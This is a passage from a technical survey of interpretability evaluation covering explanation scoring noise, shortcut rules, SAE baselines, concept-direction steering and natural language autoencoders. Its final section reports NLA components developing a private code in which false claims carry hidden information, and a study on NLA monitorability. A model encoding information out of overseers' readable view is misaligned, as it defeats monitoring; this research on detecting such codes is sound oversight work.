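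Other results do not fit this account. For one Pythia-160M latent, all five samples led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variables, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. If the test passages had shown another concept, the detection score should have varied too, but it was 0.65 every time.

There is also a pattern in the averages. If each latent's score changed for reasons of its own, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the mean over 240 latents would vary by only about 0.02. The actual means were much further apart:

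| Mean simulation score | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The samples come in the same order on both models, although the latents have nothing to do with each other. This suggests a cause in the pipeline that affects all latents at once, perhaps something tied to the random seed of each draw. On Pythia-160M, the variance of the five means is about 0.046, and the average variance between latents within a sample is about 0.072. The common shift therefore makes up

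0.046 / (0.046 + 0.072) ≈ 39%

of all the variation in this experiment, and polysemanticity is an unlikely cause of it. The simulation test itself may also be unusually noisy. According to the description in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, but the published prompt asks for one number per text, which would leave far fewer numbers to correlate.

### Rules that never read the explanation

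Comparing versions of a pipeline cannot reveal a flaw that all of them share. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws by scoring public test items with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the text.

The main example is a set of 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random latents for GPT-2 Small. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the latent and five that don't. In the active passages, the program marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In the inactive ones, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which is the average number of active tokens per active passage, including weakly active ones, rounded up. The inactive passages therefore get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

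A rule can exploit this by answering "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the fixed number. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same items. However, Chen gives the rule the fixed number, which comes from the activations. A second version doesn't use that number and answers "yes" when an item has fewer marks than the most heavily marked item in its run. Chen found this version after seeing the data, then preregistered a test of it, unchanged, on 500 new latents. It scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

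Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning a version of its scoring program. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of items in all 2,030 runs the study used, which is good evidence that it is right.

Position is another clue, because the program cuts 17-token windows around the strongest token, which puts that token exactly in the middle of 91% of the active GPT-2 Small passages. A "simulator" that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest has an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations.

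OpenAI's test sequences for GPT-2 XL have a different shortcut, which comes from top-and-random sampling. Chen splits the simulation score into a part within sequences and a part between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within sequences, and r_b is the correlation between the sequences' average true and predicted activations. The value η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between sequences, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a simulator gives every token in a sequence the same value, η̂ is 1, the first term is 0, and the score is at most η.

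For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A predictor that knew how active each sequence is, but nothing about its tokens, would therefore score higher than GPT-4. Predicting 1 for the first five sequences in each file, where OpenAI lists the strongest ones, and 0 for the others gives 0.227. GPT-4 did not see that order, but a vague label that only matches the topic of the strongest excerpts can raise the score in the same way. A single correlation does not show how much of a score comes from identifying the active sequences.

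### Do the shortcuts change any conclusions?

Language models may not exploit the marks, even though the counting rule can. Chen rebuilt the items so that active and inactive passages had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main original scorers, changed by only 0.001. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. It may have used position as a clue, or those passages may have been harder to judge.

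To test whether a scorer can work without these clues, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, placed the strongest token at a random position, and added randomly chosen windows. Predicting activity on the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Two models were clearly using the explanations, because their correlations fell almost to zero when the explanations were shuffled between latents. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text, fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

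The shuffled control shows only that a label carries some information about its unit, so an incomplete label for a polysemantic unit can pass. If a unit responds to both legal citations and recipes, the label "legal citations" would pass easily despite omitting the recipes.

Chen did not show that any published ranking of latents or dictionaries is wrong. Jev's scores for 49 latents on Neuronpedia's short passages and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.73, and the registered test found no evidence that the position clue had changed the order. That test was weak, though. A position clue that Chen planted in real data raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering. In the one published comparison between dictionaries that Chen could rescore, removing the mark clues changed the gap by 0.004. The published gap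 was 0.03, but Chen did not reproduce it with Llama 3.1 70B using either set of marks.

### Latents from untrained models

A score can also be accurate for a latent without showing what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with random weights, using either the weights from before training or random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested explanations for 100 latents per SAE.

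In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random versions overlapped. They were close to chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that the random models do well because a given word still enters the network as the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. The label "the word 'bank'" would then be accurate, although the network has learned nothing about banks.

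A measure of variety did separate the models. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token i. With logarithms to base 2, a latent active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract properties. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not grow in this way. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since a latent active on unrelated words has it too, and it was consistently high in the noise control.

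However, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap between trained and random versions of their smallest models. SAEs also found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words. They also accept that an SAE may describe a random network correctly if the network does little more than pass on the structure of its input. In that case, the scores would be accurate but would not be evidence of learned features.

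### Latents with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE instead. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder's. A third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

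| Test | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one property of the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps show that these tests reward much more than finding the right directions. They do not show that training adds nothing, because each baseline still learns a lot. If the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and interpretability scores depend only on that. The soft-frozen baseline is freer than its name suggests. With r as the random start and f as a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1, the direction

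d = 0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. If the encoder is fixed, each latent responds to a random direction, and training can change only its activation threshold and its decoder direction. Even random directions can look meaningful, however, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

An experiment with artificial data avoids these doubts because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activation vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 random feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE, with the correct size and sparsity, each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally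 common.

Explained variance can mislead in real models too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction holds about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second training run.

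### Controls for automated scores

Each of these problems has a check that researchers can run alongside the usual score.

| Control | Procedure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Draw new examples several times and report the ICC and the overlap between top latents | Scores that depend on the choice of examples |
| Explanation-free rules | Report the best such rule on the same items | Items that give away the answer |
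| Shuffled explanations | Score each unit with another unit's label | Scores that do not depend on the label |
| Matched marks and random crops | Give active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, and vary the position of the peak | Scorers that rely on marks or position |
| Within-sequence correlation | Report it separately from the total | Credit for recognising active passages but not active tokens |
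| Randomised model | Train and score a dictionary on a model with random weights | Labels that reflect the input text and not learned computation |
| Frozen dictionary | Fix the encoder or decoder at random values | Tests that hardly depend on learned directions |

For repeated samples, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top latents of at least twice the chance level. It also recommends that researchers report the corpus, the number of examples and how they chose them, the number of samples, and the exact explainer. Chen adds a check for recomputed activations, because leaving out the marker that opens a text reduced their typical correlation with the stored activations from 0.98 to 0.08 on Neuronpedia's short passages.

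The time and computation required vary widely. The sampling experiment on Pythia-160M took 5,970 calls to a language model and about six hours. A randomised model or a frozen dictionary requires training another SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Explanation-free rules need no language model, so researchers can apply them to any set of test items before running a scorer.

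## Concept directions scored by detection, steering and isolation

Scores for neurons and latents measure how well a text describes a given unit. Researchers can also start with a concept, such as "snow" or "refusing a request", and look for a direction in activation space that represents it. This suits distributed features, because a direction can combine any number of neurons. The label is fixed in advance, unlike in OpenAI's search for easily explained directions in GPT-2 XL, so the score measures how well the direction fits the label. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, address the reverse task of naming the concept that an unlabelled vector represents.

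### From a concept to a direction

The two most common methods both need activation vectors from texts with the concept and texts without it. The difference-of-means direction is

w = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

A linear probe instead learns w and a constant b by training. It turns each activation vector into a probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

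Training minimises the average of −log p on texts with the concept and −log(1 − p) on texts without it.

Take two neurons that respond to weather in general. Snow raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1.

| Amount of weather in the passage | Activations without snow | Activations with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Little | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Some | (4, 4) | (5, 3) |
| A lot | (6, 6) | (7, 5) |

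Neither neuron reliably identifies snow. The first has activations of 3, 5 and 7 with snow and 2, 4 and 6 without it, so its AUC is only 0.67. The second has an AUC of 0.33, or 0.67 if a low activation counts as a sign of snow. The difference of means is (5, 3) − (4, 4) = (1, −1), so the projection is the first neuron minus the second. The projection is 2 on every passage with snow and 0 on every other passage, so its AUC is 1.

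The two methods can also give different directions. Suppose snow raises the first neuron's activation by 1 but does not change the second's, so that the snow passages are (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6). The difference of means is now (1, 0), which is the first neuron alone and has an AUC of 0.67. A probe can still learn a multiple of (1, −1), which has an AUC of 1 because subtracting the second neuron removes the general weather signal.

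The probe is the better detector here, but the difference of means is better for adding snow to a passage. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), to (4, 4) gives (5, 4), which is what the matching snow passage produces. Adding the probe direction, (1, −1), gives (5, 3), which none of these passages produces.

A score for a concept direction can therefore test several things:

- **Detection:** whether the projection w · h separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The metrics are the same as for a label on a neuron.
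- **Steering:** whether the output changes as expected when researchers replace h with h + αw while the model writes. The number α sets the strength.
- **Isolation:** whether other features keep their values when researchers change this one.

### AxBench's comparison of detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested detection and steering on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that include each concept, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary texts without it. Methods that learn from examples had 144 texts per concept. The test set of about 72 texts also included harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

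For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that keeps mentioning snow but ignores the instruction scores 0. Wu and colleagues chose the strength α on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, which avoids rewarding a strength that did well only by chance.

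| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
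| Word counts only | 0.914 | – |

A classifier that only counts words reached a detection score of 0.914, which makes the other high scores less impressive. The texts with and without a concept mostly came from different models, so some of the word differences may have nothing to do with the concept. Real text also contains far fewer positive examples than the test data, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed when the researchers added 3,600 negatives per concept, making about 1% of the texts positive.

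SAE latents did badly at detection when the researchers relied on Neuronpedia's labels. Using the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from the labels rather than the dictionary. Wu and colleagues note that these labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The steering score, however, fell slightly when latents were picked this way.

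The same mismatch is clearer for the linear probe, which detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. One possible reason, suggested by the two-neuron example, is that a probe's direction also includes whatever helps to cancel background signals. Even the difference of means steered much less well than prompting. It beat the SAE latents in 58.7% of comparisons, with ties counting half, so its advantage over them for a typical concept was modest.

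Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results undersell SAEs. They matched latents to the topic tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent counted as predicting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. The researchers scored each match with a version of F1 calculated as if one post in 1,000 had the tag:

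2 × TPR / (2 × TPR + 999 × FPR + FNR)

TPR is the share of tagged posts predicted yes, FNR is the share of tagged posts predicted no, and FPR is the share of untagged posts predicted yes. The factor of 999 strongly favours latents that are almost never active on other subjects.

They kept the 50 best matches for each site, after filtering out rare tags and latents with little effect on the output. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA result, although prompting was still better. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. The results are also weak evidence about the average latent, because only the best matches were kept. But the chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of latent mattered as well as the wording of the labels.

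### Predicting when steering will fail

Average scores hide large differences between concepts and between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier findings that a vector with a positive average effect can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Braun studied steering in Llama 2 7B Chat using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on the desired and undesired answers.

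Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs had high cosine similarity to the overall vector, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along that vector. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful steering vector may not be the only direction for its concept. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

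Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 datasets. They define steerability as a slope: how much the model's preference for the desired answer rises with each unit of steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

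where μ is the difference of means, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activation vectors for desired and undesired answers. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. The correlation remained at 0.74 after the researchers controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

In the first snow example, μ is (1, −1), with squared length 2. Each neuron has a variance of about 2.67 in each group, so the total is 10.67 and the SNR is about 0.19. The SNR is low even though the projection separates the passages perfectly, because it also includes variation unrelated to snow.

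Such variation still matters when the direction comes from a limited number of texts. With n independent texts of each kind, the random error in the estimated direction has an average squared length of (V₊ + V₋)/n. The ratio of signal to error is therefore

‖μ‖² / ((V₊ + V₋)/n) = n × SNR

With an SNR of 0.19, five texts of each kind give an error about as large as the signal. With 100 of each, the error's squared length falls to about 5% of the signal's. More texts do not help if something else, such as a particular style of answer, always accompanies the concept in the training data.

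An experiment with artificial activations supports the idea that SNR measures how well the direction has been estimated. Bhattarai and Alhanai mixed one known feature with many others in superposition and calculated its difference-of-means direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely this direction matched the true one. Its correlation with the number of other active features was only −0.33, and its correlation with the greatest overlap between features was close to zero. The true direction is unknown in the real models, so the results there are only correlational. They also concern preferences between fixed answers, and a vector that shifts those preferences might still make free text less fluent.

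### Changing a city's country but not its language

A steering vector for "Japan" could make a model say that Paris is in Japan, but it might also make the model say that Parisians speak Japanese. Neither a detection score nor *AxBench*'s steering score would penalize the second change. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for such side effects. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with several attributes. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

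To test a direction for "continent", the researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the projection onto that direction. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the projection there with Tokyo's. With a direction φ of length 1, the new activation vector is

h_new = h_Paris + (φ · h_Tokyo − φ · h_Paris) φ

Everything at right angles to φ stays as it was. The same formula works for several directions at once. If the model now answers "Asia", the direction carries the continent. The researchers make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". Two scores summarise the results:

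- The cause score is the share of replacements that change the target attribute to the other entity's value.
- The isolation score is the share of replacements that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes.

The disentanglement score is their average. The 2024 experiments used Llama 2 7B, which is now of historical interest. The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, first for entities and then for prompt wordings that were not in the method's training data.

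| What the researchers replaced | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions from DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS adjusts its directions until swapping the values along them makes the model give the intended answer, whereas a probe is trained only to predict the attribute.

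A replacement with no effect gets a baseline score of 50%, because its cause score is 0 and its isolation score is 1. The SAE latents scored below this baseline. One reason is that an SAE does not reconstruct activation vectors exactly, and the error can disturb other attributes.

Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with every supervised method. Language and continent were easier to separate. Changing the continent with ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The version trained for isolation considerably reduced such side effects.

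A correct direction can still get a low isolation score. Country determines continent, so a model that places Paris in Japan could reasonably place it in Asia too. A perfect "country" direction would then lose points because the continent changed to match the false country. The test cannot distinguish this case from a direction that mixes two attributes.

Replacement tests on other tasks and newer models gave a similar ranking. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and other tasks, using models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. DAS again worked best, and SAE latents were no better than the plain entries of the activation vector. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts the *RAVEL* test to dictionaries by training a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. On this version, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a cause score of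 0.6 and an isolation score of 0.65 for an SAE that varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the input.

The average of 0.625 is above the 0.5 baseline. Other SAEs of similar sparsity had about half the cause score and a lower isolation score, so their average was probably below 0.5.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The location of a city is reducible if latitude and longitude vary independently, because each can have its own direction. A set of dog breeds is reducible too, because a text about one breed is usually not about another.

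To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and looked at the activation vectors that each group rebuilds on its own. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle. If d runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, each day has the position

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
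|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second axis | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

A researcher who treated the first axis as a unit might label it "Sunday, Monday or Tuesday". Over the seven days, this label has a correlation of 0.92 with the activation, which would count as an excellent score. But the axis gives Tuesday the same value as Sunday, and Thursday the same value as Friday, so both axes are needed to identify the day.

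The choice of axes is also arbitrary. Rotating them by a seventh of a turn changes the label to "Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday", although the model stays the same. Labels for the individual SAE latents, such as "Monday", may be accurate, but they omit the order of the days. A useful description has to cover the whole plane, for example "the day of the week, given by the angle".

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". The models solved 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday problems, and did better on months. They then trained a probe to find the circle in the activation vector for the starting day. The researchers moved the vector to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.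 When they tried positions across the whole plane in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the position's angle.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* by moving the activation in equal steps around the circle in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found seven separate states, with later layers changing little near each day and rapidly between days.

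Times of day shifted the position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed near one of the days rather than between them, and moved towards the centre. When the sentence was evenly split between the two days, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than in sentences that named one day firmly. The description of the plane might therefore need a second part, with the angle giving the day and the distance from the centre giving how definite the day is.

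### Information the model may not use

A common objection to probes is that they can find information the model doesn't use. Suppose snow raises the activations of two neurons by the same amount, but only the first affects later layers. A probe on either neuron would detect snow perfectly, with the same AUC, but changing the second neuron would have no effect on the output.

In a real example, Gupta and colleagues moved activations along the weekday circle, up to halfway towards the next or previous day, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If these small shifts carried the time of day, the predicted hour should have changed, but it moved by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

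Interventions of this kind answer the objection for the step they test, but they do not show how the model uses the information afterwards. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. It does not add by rotating the circle, even though moving the starting day around the circle changes the answer.

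They also copied the relevant part of the activation vector from a month problem into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. The circle is present where the model reads the starting month or day. The model combines the two numbers at the last token in layer 18, but a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

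When an intervention has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as with the six neurons behind "an". For this reason, Engels and colleagues set the rest of the activation vector to its average, which removes possible backups at that point in the model.

A successful intervention can also mislead if it pushes the activation to values that no text produces. Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's sums with probes trained on ordinary addition, but only after increasing the relevant signals tenfold. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation. Replacing a projection with its value from another text, as in *RAVEL*, keeps the size of the change realistic, but the resulting vector may still be one that no text produces.

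## Text written for a direction or a whole activation vector

Tests of concept directions start with a concept and look for a vector that represents it. Sometimes a researcher instead starts with a vector, such as an unlabeled steering vector or a model's whole activation vector at one token, and needs text that explains it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write a description of the vector, and maximally-activating example metamodels (MAEMs) write passages that produce a similar vector.

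Neither method requires choosing a neuron or latent first, so a distributed feature isn't necessarily harder to describe than one with its own neuron. But a whole activation vector carries many features, so a description of it contains many claims, and a single score doesn't show which of them are right.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic published the method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation vector h inserted where the numbers for a token would normally go. It writes a description z of four or five short snippets. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate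 ĥ of the original vector. Training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

where E is the average over many activation vectors. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation vector, so always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The vectors all have length 1, so the error depends only on the angle between them: ‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ). The denominator of the FVE is 1 − ‖h̄‖². If ‖h̄‖² is 0.5, an FVE of 0.75 means an average cosine of about 0.94. If the activation vectors are more alike and ‖h̄‖² is 0.8, the same cosine gives an FVE of only about 0.38, because always guessing the mean already gives a low error.

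Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never been given an activation vector in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the vectors from the lists. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

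The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of the same vector, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. With the finished NLAs, paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

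### One score for many claims

An invented example shows how the claims in an explanation share one score. Suppose that, after subtracting the mean, the activation vector for a passage on Korean history is the sum of three features at right angles: the topic (size 3), the style of a chronicle (size 1), and a particular king (size 0.5). Its squared length is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25. For simplicity, the vectors keep their original lengths, and the reconstructor adds the right amount of each feature the explanation mentions. The direction for another king of the same dynasty has a cosine of 0.8 with the right king's direction.

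| Description | Share of squared length recovered |
|---|---|
| Korean history | 88% |
| Korean history, chronicle style | 98% |
| Korean history, chronicle style, the right king | 100% |
| Korean history, chronicle style, another king of the dynasty | 99% |
| Korean history, chronicle style, an unrelated person | 95% |

Leaving out the king costs only about two percentage points, so a description can omit a small feature and still score very well. Naming the wrong king scores higher than naming no king at all. In general, omitting a feature of size s adds s² to the squared error. Replacing it with a false one of the same size, whose direction has a cosine of ρ with the true one, adds

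2s²(1 − ρ)

which is less than s² whenever ρ is above 0.5. A reconstructor that has learned to distrust names can add a smaller amount, ρs, of the false feature. The added error is then s²(1 − ρ²), so a false claim helps whenever ρ is positive.

### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor distinguished true claims from false ones. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and check them against the text. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

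Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. We would expect this order from the example of the two kings. But the differences were clear only on average, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

Redundancy may be one reason. If a description mentions the Joseon dynasty twice, deleting either mention has almost no effect, even though both are true. Removing one of the six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B had little effect for the same reason.

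False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the theme of a text were more often right than claims about details. For example, the NLA's description for a passage on Korean historical records included a specific source that is not in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and checking any hypothesis by another method.

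### False claims that reconstruction depends on

Deleting a claim also shortens the description and removes its topic words. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead replaced each claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the text unchanged. The score was a cosine similarity rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 0.84, but changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims.

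The real share is probably higher. In a related check, a topic known to be in the vector was detectable only 28% of the time. If the test on claims is equally insensitive, the real share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. The result also depends on careful editing. When a different model wrote the edits, it often changed more than the claim being tested, which inflated the share about sevenfold.

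Further changes to the text showed what the score does depend on:

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

The score depends mostly on the description's general meaning and little on its details. Many details may not be in the vector in a readable form. Linear probes were about one-third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. If the details aren't readable, an NLA that has learned to write about them would have to guess.

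Dingeto found a different problem in a small model trained on artificial stories, where the truth is always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. Later she juggles and finds a bead, but the tested vector comes from an earlier token, so it cannot contain these last two facts. The NLA's description scored 0.94:

| Claim in the description | True? | Fall in the score when the claim changes |
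|---|---|---|
| The story is about Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

Three false claims affect the reconstruction more than the only true one does. Training has in effect given the verbalizer and reconstructor a private code, in which "paint" carries information unrelated to painting. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

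Tests with a separate reconstructor gave mixed results for the released NLAs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) found no sign of a private code in the NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Gemma 3 12B, the NLA's own reconstructor recovered activations from the descriptions better than an outside one did, which suggests that some private conventions had developed.

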